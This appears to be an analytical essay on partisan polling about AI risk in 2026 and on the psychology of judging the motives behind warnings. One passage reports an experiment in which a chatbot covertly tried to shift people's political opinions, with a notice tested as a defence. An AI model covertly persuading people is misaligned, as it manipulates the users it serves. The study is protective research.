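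*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) does use real party names, but it links them to misconduct. In one experiment, some Americans read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively and others read about Republicans doing so. This did little to lower their opinion of the accused party. In a sample of 1,477 people who rated Republicans far above Democrats, 41% supported an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI, so the idea had some Republican support two years before Trump's hoax posts.

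Other evidence is only correlational. Green Party supporters in Germany and Democrats in the United States are more likely than other parties' supporters to favor moderating what AI systems produce, according to *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). They may be following their party leaders, who express similar views, or they may have favored regulation more to begin with.

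Party leaders could use people's differing expectations about AI's economic effects to divide voters. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians that grouped people into four categories by these expectations. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies that would delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs already lined up with party preferences, and the researchers warned that politicians could exploit them. Battiston and colleagues are more doubtful about how much politicians would gain, citing earlier research in which offshoring increased support for candidates who promised to protect workers more than automation and AI did.

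### The partisan gap reversed before the hoax posts

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites a 2019 report in which Democrats were more supportive of developing AI. Pew Research Center found Republicans more concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but the parties were about level in 2025, at 50% and 51%.

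By September 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans about AI's risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called those risks "very serious." Pew had found a one-point gap between the parties a year earlier, but it asked a different question, so the two polls don't show how much the gap grew.

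The change began well before Trump called AI risk a hoax. *Support for AI Development* (2024), an automated daily survey, found higher average support for developing AI among Republicans than Democrats from December 2024 onward. Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress the month before. It suggests that people may be more supportive of a powerful new technology when their own party is in charge. If so, some Republicans relaxed because they trusted the incoming government, and could have done so without hearing Trump talk about AI.

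Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that by May 2026, Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters but still skeptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were mostly "not buying this idea" that no regulation was best.

The gap could also have widened without Republicans becoming less worried. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and barely changed among conservatives. If the parties followed the same pattern, most of the change came from Democrats. Some of them may have been reacting against Trump, and others may just have been responding to the news.

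Opinions of the companies have become partisan too. In May, John Gerzema, who heads The Harris Poll, said the AI firms in its reputation survey had "all shifted to the right," except Anthropic, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Earlier that year, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company ruled out some uses of its technology, including fully autonomous weapons. September's best-known warnings therefore reached Republicans from people at Anthropic, a company their president had already punished.

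### Which questions divide the parties

Polls from September 2026 found partisan gaps ranging from about zero to 68 points. Landymore reports the Politico poll's results for Harris and Trump voters. The data center figures come from a New York Times/Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters, quoted in Stan's *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (2026). The Associated Press reported the results of the AP-NORC poll, conducted September 24–28.

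| Poll | Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 |
| New York Times/Siena | Oppose building data centers for AI | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
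| Politico | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| *Trump and AI* | Prioritize safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |

The question that names Trump divides the parties most, because people's answers largely reflect their opinion of him. Questions about data centers and the speed of AI development come next, and Trump has taken a side on both. He called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History."

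In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans thought it important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, goals that hardly any politician opposes. They differed much more on goals that the parties already fight about. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

The YouGov and Politico results could both be true of the same public, even though they look contradictory. In a hypothetical poll, 53% of Democrats say the risks are very serious and 27% say somewhat serious, compared with 29% and 41% of Republicans. The gap between the parties is 24 points if the pollster reports only the "very serious" answers, but 10 points (80% to 70%) if the pollster combines the two.

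This can't be the whole explanation, because Harris and Trump voters were about equally likely to choose Politico's strongest answer, that it is "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. The subject of the questions probably matters too, since YouGov asked about AI's risks in general, which would include environmental harm, while Politico asked only about the destruction of humanity. Politico also started polling the day before Trump's first hoax posts, while YouGov polled after them, on September 18–21. The cue could therefore explain some of the difference, but neither poll can show whether it did.

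The smallest gap in the table might be due to chance. If the *Trump and AI* poll reached about 350 supporters of each party, the margin of error on the difference between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{350} + \frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{350}} \approx 0.063$$

or about six points, and weighting would make it somewhat larger.

Other polls found similarly modest gaps on existential risk and regulation. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten humanity's future, and that 66% and 54% wanted strict regulation. Party had no significant effect on views of regulation once the researchers adjusted for ideology, age and other traits, although adjusting for ideology removes much of what separates the parties in the first place. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 76% of Democrats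 and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about policy. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but 44% favored pausing development and 40% favored continuing it. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, attributes much of the difference to Trump voters' wish to stay ahead of China. In the weighted-sum model, Trump and Harris voters see a similar danger, but Trump voters give competition more weight.

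### What party leaders said in September

On September 14, Trump posted about AI seven times in almost ten hours, according to Reese (2026), a commentator hostile to him. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He also called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). These messages are hard to reconcile, since a harmless technology would not need a strong president to control it. But the comparison with impeachment was a powerful cue for Republicans, many of whom already saw the impeachments as attacks by Democrats.

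Five days later, Trump named the other side, listing "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" among the hoaxes he attributed to the "Radical Left Dumocrats." He wrote that it had begun with an attack on data centers. As Stan points out, the New York Times/Siena survey had just found that 47% of Republicans opposed building data centers for AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the data center companies had dug their own grave.

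Republican leaders who sided with Trump narrowed his claim or changed the subject to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the president was only denying that everyone would "be dead in 10 years." A Republican could accept this narrower claim and still want safety tests. Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but he didn't say where Xi had announced it.

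Senator Ted Cruz of Texas put the China argument bluntly when he told Politico, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots," as quoted by a critic, Nellis (2026), in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. Cruz was not warning about AI, but he took the danger for granted and disputed only who should control the technology. His argument gives Republicans a reason to oppose a slowdown without calling the danger a hoax.

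More than a dozen Republican lawmakers contradicted President Trump by telling the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax." Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described a "Terminator risk," in which AI systems become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America." Other Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab but also distrusted AI companies, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

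The split began before the hoax posts. Republican leaders had twice failed to pass *preemption*, a measure to stop states from regulating AI, by attaching it to bills that Congress had to pass. Trump then signed an executive order asking officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework (Toscano and Stone, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Trump ally, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to create a federal program for evaluating advanced AI. By October, Hawley's "populist push" against AI had exposed a rift in the party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

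Trump's position then became less clear. On September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. A Republican who wanted to follow Trump could now conclude either that the danger was a hoax or that it was real and Trump was dealing with it.

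### Whether Republican opinion followed

There is little sign that Trump talked Republicans out of worrying about AI in September. Just after his posts of September 14, 73% of Republicans said they prioritized safety over innovation. Two weeks later, about half still thought AI was developing too fast.

Republicans also rated Trump lower on AI than on his job overall. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of them approved of how he was handling his job, but only 40% approved of how he was handling AI policy. Most of the difference came from people with no opinion, since 42% were not sure and only 18% disapproved. Republican concern about AI may not last, because people without a settled view are the easiest for a leader to win over.

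None of these figures measures a change. Annenberg interviewed many of the same people in both its 2026 surveys, so a third survey of them could show whether worry fell only among Republicans who had heard about the posts. However, the summer interviews ended almost two months before September 14.

The effect would also be hard to isolate because Republicans heard Trump and the warnings in the same week. Trump's reply could have made some Republicans much less worried without changing the party's average, if Coxon's resignation made others more worried.

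### The comparison with climate change

Climate change shows how far apart the parties can move. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. A decade later, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans. Trump himself compared AI with climate change when he mentioned the "Global Warming Scam" in a post about AI.

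That split seems to have formed partly because Republicans reacted against Democratic leaders, not only because Republican leaders denied the problem. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula measured how often American news stories about the climate included messages from each party's politicians, and compared this with changes in public skepticism. Democrats calling for action appeared often, and Republican skepticism tended to rise after their messages became more frequent. The timing can't prove that the messages caused the skepticism, since Democrats may have spoken up when the issue was already becoming contentious.

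If AI follows the same course, prominent Democrats could drive Republicans away from AI safety even if Trump never mentions the subject again. But there are several reasons to doubt that AI will follow that course.

Neither party has a clear position on AI yet, so voters can't easily take sides. In *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Rothschild (2026) reports that voters in the New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans over Democrats on the issue by only 42% to 40%, and describes the Democrats as lacking a unified vision. The lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. The AP-NORC poll found that about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better.

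The oil and AI industries also behaved differently. Many oil companies cast doubt on global warming, which was in their interest. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the people who sell it, so a Republican who usually sides with business has no clear business position to follow. However, those warnings also raise suspicions.

People also have more direct experience of AI. Few Americans in the 1990s could see global warming for themselves, so they had to rely on what others told them. A voter with a rising electric bill or a chatbot at work can judge AI partly from experience. This may be why Trump's enthusiasm failed to make data centers popular with Republicans. Experience offers less protection against party leaders' cues about extinction, which nobody has experienced.

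Finally, the partisan split over climate took about a decade to develop, while the latest of these polls came only weeks after Trump's hoax posts. Republicans were still worried in late September, but that is weak evidence of what they will think in 2030.

### Whether partisan champions harm a popular cause

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about what to do when a polarizing politician takes up their cause. Some fear that the issue will become associated with one party and the other will turn against it. The post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that this is unlikely for a cause as popular as regulating AI companies.

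On this view, championing a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what the post calls the "Minneapolis occupation" when Democrats attacked him, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's handling of the border did not make him want looser controls. When Senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record license plates, many right-wing users shared his post and said they disliked him but agreed. The post adds that Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause, and that people with large partisan audiences can make the issue too important for him to ignore.

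These examples are better evidence about politicians than about voters. They suggest that a president may give up an unpopular policy under partisan attack, which matters a great deal if the aim is to change Trump's policy. They don't show that Republican voters kept their opinions when a Democrat agreed with them. The people who shared Sanders' post chose to do so, and those he put off may have said nothing. The tariff and border disputes were also central to national politics, while voters rank AI near the bottom of their concerns. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for independent safety standards, but people may change their minds more easily about something they rarely think about.

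The case for caution draws on research by Jacobson and colleagues, who surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws. The parties often cooperated at first because nobody had settled what kind of problem AI was. This let sponsors practice what the researchers call *subsystem shopping*, or attaching a bill to whichever policy area has the most favorable politics. For example, a bill about AI in disaster planning may attract both parties, while one framed as consumer protection may revive an old dispute between them.

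The researchers name four things that can set off partisan conflict: how sponsors define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for it, and which policy area it falls under. They argue that academics with credibility in both parties can keep a bill bipartisan, while advocates associated with one party, including civil rights groups and technology executives, can provoke the other. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organized and mild proposals gave way to stricter ones.

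This evidence has limits too. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it. The case studies covered laws that passed, so they can't show how often a partisan sponsor caused a bill to fail. Legislators also know far more than voters do about who is behind a proposal, and they have to work with or against those people.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. The post also favors funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, and cautious advocates would welcome Republican champions like Hawley. The two sides disagree about whether a famous Democrat does more harm by alienating Republicans than good by drawing attention to the issue.

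A survey experiment could measure part of this. Researchers could describe the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to four random groups, naming Hawley, Blumenthal, both or neither as its sponsor. Suppose 70% of Republicans support the bill when they read no name and 62% when they read only Blumenthal's, while Democratic support rises from 80% to 86%. If the parties are equally large, his name costs the bill one point of support on average:

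$$0.5 \times (-8) + 0.5 \times (+6) = -1$$

The average could be misleading, however, because a bill that needs a Republican president's signature may depend more on the eight points it lost than on the six it gained. Since every participant would have to read about the bill, the experiment also couldn't test whether partisan champions get people to pay attention, which is the main benefit claimed for them. To measure that, researchers would need to track news coverage and each party's opinions after a well-known politician takes up the issue.

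## How people judge the motives behind a warning

A Republican who turns against an AI bill after seeing Blumenthal's name on it has probably guessed at Blumenthal's motives. People make similar guesses about anyone who warns them of a danger. Psychologists have studied these guesses since at least the 1950s, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI. Their work helps explain why the same warning can alarm one listener and annoy another.

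### Two reasons to doubt a speaker

Someone who hears a warning may think the speaker is mistaken or is not saying what he believes. The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken deliberately created each doubt in an experiment published in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how the experiment worked.

Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river. Some participants knew whether he had worked with environmental groups or with industry. Some knew whether his audience was environmentalists and tourism businesses or the company's workers.

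Eagly and colleagues identified two suspicions that made a pro-environment speech less persuasive. When the speaker was a lawyer with an environmental past, participants found him sincere but thought his background had distorted his view of the facts, which the researchers called *knowledge bias*. When he addressed environmentalists, participants found him insincere because he might have been telling them what they wanted to hear, which is *reporting bias*. The speech was more persuasive when the lawyer had an industrial past or spoke to workers whose employer it threatened.

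In everyday speech, "I don't trust him" can mean "I think he is lying" or "I think he is wrong." The psychologist Laura Wallace, quoted by Courthouse News, illustrates the difference with a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. Hardly anyone believes her, though everyone thinks she is honest. Listeners may likewise think that an AI researcher whose friends all expect extinction is sincere but mistaken. They may suspect an executive who needs investors of saying things he doesn't believe.

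In Wood's account, a listener uses the speaker's background and audience to predict what he will say before the speech. Afterward she asks why he said what he did, uses the answer to judge whether he is biased, and only then changes her opinion or keeps it. If his interests could explain the message, she attributes it less to the facts, which psychologists call *discounting*. If he spoke despite his interests, she attributes it more to the facts, which they call *augmentation*.

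### Speaking against one's interest

In the best-known test of augmentation, in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people arguments about how much power the justice system should have and varied who was making them. A criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker law enforcement, which would have benefited him, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to the Rozenberg Quarterly textbook *Being Human*.

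Wood lists nine studies from 1942 to 1976 in which people generally found a speaker more honest and more persuasive when he said something they didn't expect from him. But in a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility yet persuaded people as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. Later research on "reluctant" witnesses found that they persuaded about as well as neutral ones, and that both did better than biased ones. Speaking against one's interest may therefore keep a speaker from being discounted as biased, without making him more persuasive than a neutral speaker.

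Wood also suspected that augmentation fails when a claim is extreme. Listeners who find a position far from anything they could accept may refuse to believe that the facts led anyone to it, and look for another explanation even if the speaker had nothing to gain. Many people find the claim that AI will kill everyone within a decade that extreme. If Wood was right, a speaker's sacrifice could add more credibility to a warning of serious accidents than to a warning of extinction.

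How people judge the motives behind a warning depends on what they expected the speaker to say. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) give the example of a Republican legislator, whom people expect to favor tax cuts. People have no such shared expectation of an AI executive, so some will hear his warning as an admission against his own interest, like a criminal's call for tougher courts, and others will hear it as advertising.

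### How much suspicion should weaken a warning

Probability theory shows how far a reasonable listener should discount a warning. Ray, a hypothetical listener, thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI danger is real, then hears someone warn about it. He assumes that an honest speaker would have a 90% chance of giving the warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, since honest people make mistakes. He assumes that a self-interested speaker, who gains from alarm, would have a 90% chance of giving it either way.

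By Bayes' rule, Ray's new belief should be

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times f}$$

where $f$ is the chance that he would hear the warning even if the danger weren't real. That chance depends on what he thinks of the speaker:

| Chance Ray gives that the speaker is self-interested | $f$ | Ray's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 50% |
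| 50% | 0.5 | about 17% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 10% |

Moderate suspicion of a speaker's motives removes most of a warning's effect. A warning raises Ray's belief by 40 points if he fully trusts the speaker, but by only about 7 if he thinks the speaker is as likely to be self-interested as honest.

Even if Ray distrusts the warning completely, he should end up as worried as he was before he heard it. The warning would be evidence of safety only if self-interested speakers warned more often when there was no danger than when there was, which is hard to believe. So if someone becomes less worried after hearing a warning he distrusts, discounting it doesn't explain the change. He may be reacting against the speaker, or he may have expected better arguments.

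The direction of the speaker's interest matters as much as the amount of suspicion. Suppose Ray still sees a 50% chance of self-interest but thinks a self-interested speaker would want to reassure people, and so would warn only with probability 0.1 either way. Then the chance of a warning is 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't, and Ray's belief rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 36\%$$

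This is more than double the 17% he reached when he thought the speaker might gain from alarm. A pollster who asks only how much people trust AI executives would miss this difference.

### How one warning can divide people

A warning also changes what Ray thinks of the speaker. Suppose again that he sees a 50% chance that the speaker is honest and a 50% chance that he gains from alarm. Because Ray considers the danger unlikely, he expects an honest person to warn about it only 18% of the time, compared with 90% for a self-interested one. Hearing the warning therefore raises his suspicion from 50% to

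$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.18} \approx 83\%$$

Dana hears the same warning. She starts with the same 50% suspicion and the same assumptions about how speakers behave, but she was already 80% sure the danger was real. She therefore expects an honest person to warn 74% of the time, so hearing the warning raises her suspicion only to 55%.

Ray and Dana both become more worried. Ray's belief goes from 10% to 17% and Dana's from 80% to 88%. But they used to agree about the speaker, and now Ray is fairly sure the speaker is self-interested, while Dana is still undecided.

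That disagreement carries over to other subjects. Suppose the same person warns about an unrelated danger, which Ray and Dana both consider 10% likely. Ray's estimate rises to about 12% and Dana's to about 16%. Their estimates now differ because of the first warning.

The probabilities in this example are invented, and people do not do this arithmetic while reading the news. Real listeners, unlike Ray and Dana, can also be biased. The example only shows that people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still form different opinions of the person warning them. A skeptic's accusation of bad motives is therefore not in itself a sign that the skeptic is arguing in bad faith.

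### What a sacrifice can prove

A speaker can reduce suspicion with a costly signal. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees. In his model, a degree can reveal ability even if students learn nothing useful, as long as it is harder for less able people to earn. The signal works because of this difference in difficulty, so an act that is equally easy for everyone reveals nothing.

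Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic before his shares vested was supposed to work in this way. In Ray's case, suppose an honest speaker would warn *and* give up a large sum of money with probability 0.45 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. A self-interested speaker would do so with probability 0.02 either way. With his original 50% suspicion, Ray expects to see this 23.5% of the time if the danger is real and 3.5% of the time if it isn't. His belief becomes

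$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.235}{0.1 \times 0.235 + 0.9 \times 0.035} \approx 43\%$$

The warning alone would have taken him to 17%. His suspicion also falls, from 50% to about 18%.

The result depends on the assumption that a self-interested person would make the sacrifice with probability 0.02. Such a person might give up shares because he expects to earn more from a book, a rival company or a new career as a public figure. If the probability is 0.2 instead, Ray's belief reaches only about 22%. What a whistleblower stands to gain is therefore a relevant question for critics to ask, even when he has clearly lost money.

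A sacrifice can show that a speaker is sincere without showing that he is right. Even if Ray were certain that the speaker was honest, his belief in the danger would be only 50%, because honest people sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose a more easily frightened speaker always says what he believes, but warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, and gives up money half of the times he warns. His warning would raise Ray's belief to only about 14%, whether or not he gave up money.

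In 2011, some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping spent their savings on telling people that the world would end that May. The spending left little reason to suspect them of reporting bias (saying something other than what they believed), but it didn't rule out knowledge bias (believing something inaccurate because their information was skewed). To judge whether a sincere speaker is right, a listener needs other evidence, such as the speaker's past predictions, his reasons, and the views of equally informed people outside his circle.

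### Recognizing a sales pitch

The *persuasion knowledge model*, published in 1994 by the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, describes how people actually deal with persuasion, whereas Bayes' rule describes how they should reason. Friestad and Wright argue that people draw on what they know about the topic, the speaker, and persuasion itself, which they learn about over a lifetime of advertisements and arguments. When people recognize a remark as a tactic, its meaning changes. For example, a customer stops enjoying a compliment on a jacket after noticing that the speaker sells jackets.

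The 1994 article presents a theory, and Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested one of its predictions in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their minds. Participants discussed housing in the first study and one of 15 political questions in the second, such as whether traditional family ties would solve many of the country's problems. Some participants first read a short notice that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy and that people can instruct them to manipulate.

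The notice reduced the change in participants' opinions by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. In the second study, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no clear difference. If people react the same way to human speakers, a critic could reduce the effect of an executive's warning by suggesting that he has some motive, without explaining exactly what he gains.

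Without the notice, opinions shifted by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The notice lowered that shift by about 2 points, which is about a quarter, not half. The figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic or style of argument and then averaged the percentages, and the size of the shift varied a lot. The notice clearly had an effect, but "half" is one of several fair descriptions of it.

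The notice also mentioned that chatbots make honest mistakes, so it raised both of the doubts that Eagly and colleagues had distinguished. The experiment can't show which doubt protected people. Participants who had just read about manipulation may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had swayed them.

Their trust in AI in general did not clearly fall. That is mildly reassuring for people who worry that accusing one speaker of manipulation makes listeners distrust everyone, though learning to suspect one chatbot is different from learning to suspect AI executives as a group.

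People don't always resist a pitch they recognize. A psychology textbook from Macmillan includes the example of Dennis Haysbert, an actor who appears in advertisements for the insurance company Allstate. Viewers know that Allstate pays him and have no reason to think he is an expert on insurance, but he is effective because he seems likable and straightforward.

### Suspicion can wear off

Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people the same articles but attributed them to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. One article, which argued that atomic submarines were feasible, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Right after reading, people's opinions shifted more toward an article's position if its source was trustworthy. Four weeks later, this difference had disappeared.

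Hovland and Weiss were testing the explanation that people at first discount a message because they suspect the source's motives, and later remember the message but not where it came from. Psychologists call this delayed gain in persuasion the *sleeper effect*. On this account, someone who dismissed an executive's warning in September could find the idea more plausible by Christmas.

In later experiments, reminding people of the source could make them discount the message again. That limits how much the effect could help AI warnings, since news stories usually name the person who gave the warning. An argument that friends pass on without a name attached would be more likely to benefit.

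### Whether only trusted speakers can frame an issue

Critics of framing research worried that politicians could manipulate the public by choosing what to stress. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, Druckman (2001) tested whether any source could do this. In one experiment, participants read a statement about government aid to the poor that stressed either humanitarian need or the cost to the government. The statement was attributed to either Colin Powell, the retired general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. In a second experiment, participants read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally in an article attributed to either The New York Times or the National Enquirer, a tabloid.

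Hartman and Weber (2009) explain in *Who Said What?* that stressing free speech tends to make people more willing to let a hated group demonstrate, while stressing public safety tends to make them less willing. In Druckman's experiments, frames from Colin Powell and the New York Times changed people's opinions, but frames from Jerry Springer and the National Enquirer did not.

Levine and Stephenson ran a similar test on students at one American and two Canadian universities. The American students' opinions on cutting government programs to reduce debt depended on the source, the frame and the combination of the two, which broadly supports Druckman. In Canada the source mattered, but the frame alone had no significant effect.

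A problem with these tests is that Powell and Springer differ in more than credibility. Powell was also a Republican and a war hero, and participants may have found it odd that Springer had a view on welfare. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet, 24hr Nation. Some of their 2,497 American participants learned that it had won an award for independent journalism, and others that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism. About a week later, participants read a report from an invented watchdog that confirmed what they had learned, and then read opinion pieces from the outlet.

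The bad reputation lowered trust in 24hr Nation by about half a point on a five-point scale, and some of the distrust remained six days later. But the reputation had much less effect on whether the outlet's articles persuaded people. It made no detectable difference on a little-known policy of subsidizing shorter working hours. There was some evidence that a good reputation helped on gun control and tariffs, mainly when the outlet argued for the conservative side.

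Readers can rate an outlet as untrustworthy and still absorb its argument. The chatbot experiment found a clearer effect, perhaps because its notice came immediately before the conversation and was about manipulation, whereas 24hr Nation had a bad reputation for poor standards in general. If so, an accusation against an AI company should weaken a warning most when people hear both at about the same time.

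### Disliking the proposed solution

Some people reject a warning because of what they would have to accept if it were true. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) describes four experiments and surveys on this, three of them about the environment. In one, participants read a scientific statement about how much global temperatures would rise, then considered a policy to deal with the rise. Duke Today (2014) reports that when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said. When the policy relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. The type of policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

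Liberals reacted similarly when the subject was crime. Supporters of gun control were more skeptical about the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws. Solution aversion therefore doesn't seem to be limited to conservatives or to climate change.

The climate result is striking enough to need direct replication. The available polling fits it but can't confirm it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed more strongly in climate change were more likely to support climate policies, whether they were Democrats, independents or Republicans. They acknowledge that doubt about climate change may be either a cause or a result of opposing the policies.

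Solution aversion is also hard to tell apart from suspicion of the speaker's motives. A Republican who reads about warming alongside a carbon tax may conclude that scientists are exaggerating to get the tax. Much like Ray, he would then be guessing at motives, not merely avoiding an unwelcome conclusion. Researchers could separate the two by having one person describe the danger and an unconnected person, preferably an opponent of the first, propose the solution. If belief in the danger still fell, suspicion of the first speaker would be a poor explanation.

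Campaigners who warn about AI usually ask for regulation or a slowdown, so some conservatives have a reason to doubt the danger. In focus groups Engagious held in the summer of 2026, conservatives distrusted the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific measures. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

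These reactions concern the policies, and the focus groups didn't test whether a policy changed anyone's belief in the danger. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same warning, paired with a slowdown that binds either the United States alone or China as well. If Republicans in the second group rated the danger as more likely, solution aversion would apply to AI too.

### Experiments that change who gives an AI warning

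In an American survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, one in five adults trusted nobody on AI safety. The sources people did trust included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies, and independent technology journalists. But the experiment with 24hr Nation showed that people can trust a source less and still be persuaded by it almost as much, so campaigners can't tell from the survey which of these messengers would change minds.

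Brodeur and colleagues varied the messenger in their 2025 experiment on AI and the environment. A negative text lowered participants' view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The messenger mattered for only one of the many outcomes they compared, which was how much people wanted a smart refrigerator.

We can learn little about suspicion from that result, because participants had no obvious reason to suspect a scientist or a news outlet of lying about how much electricity AI uses. A better test would have used a company that sells AI chips, or one that sells an energy-saving rival, as the source.

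*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to four groups. Three groups read passages about existential risk, one by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth read a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Because both the author and the text varied between groups, even a large difference in their responses couldn't show which of the two caused it.

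The study closest to the design needed was done in China. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which 635 adults saw a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds, then rated how credible it was and how much they feared and trusted AI. The public description of the data includes the design but not the results.

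Because the sources include AI companies, the study can test whether people discount warnings from the industry. But with two kinds of risk and six sources, each of the 12 groups had only about 53 people, too few to detect any but large differences. The listed measures also include no question about motives, so lower credibility for the companies' posts could mean that people thought the companies were lying or that they thought scientists knew more. Chinese participants may also view companies and the government differently from Americans.

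None of these experiments changes only the speaker's apparent motive. A researcher could isolate motive by giving three groups the same short warning about extinction from the same former AI company employee, so that the speaker's knowledge stayed constant. The first group would be told nothing about his finances, the second that he still owns shares in the company, and the third that he gave up his shares in order to speak. A fourth group would read the same warning from a professor with no financial interest.

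Participants would estimate the risk a week before reading the warning and again afterward. They would also say whether they thought the speaker believed the warning, whether he was in a position to know, and whether public alarm would help or hurt him financially. The last question matters because people may disagree about whether someone who owns shares in AI companies gains from frightening the public.

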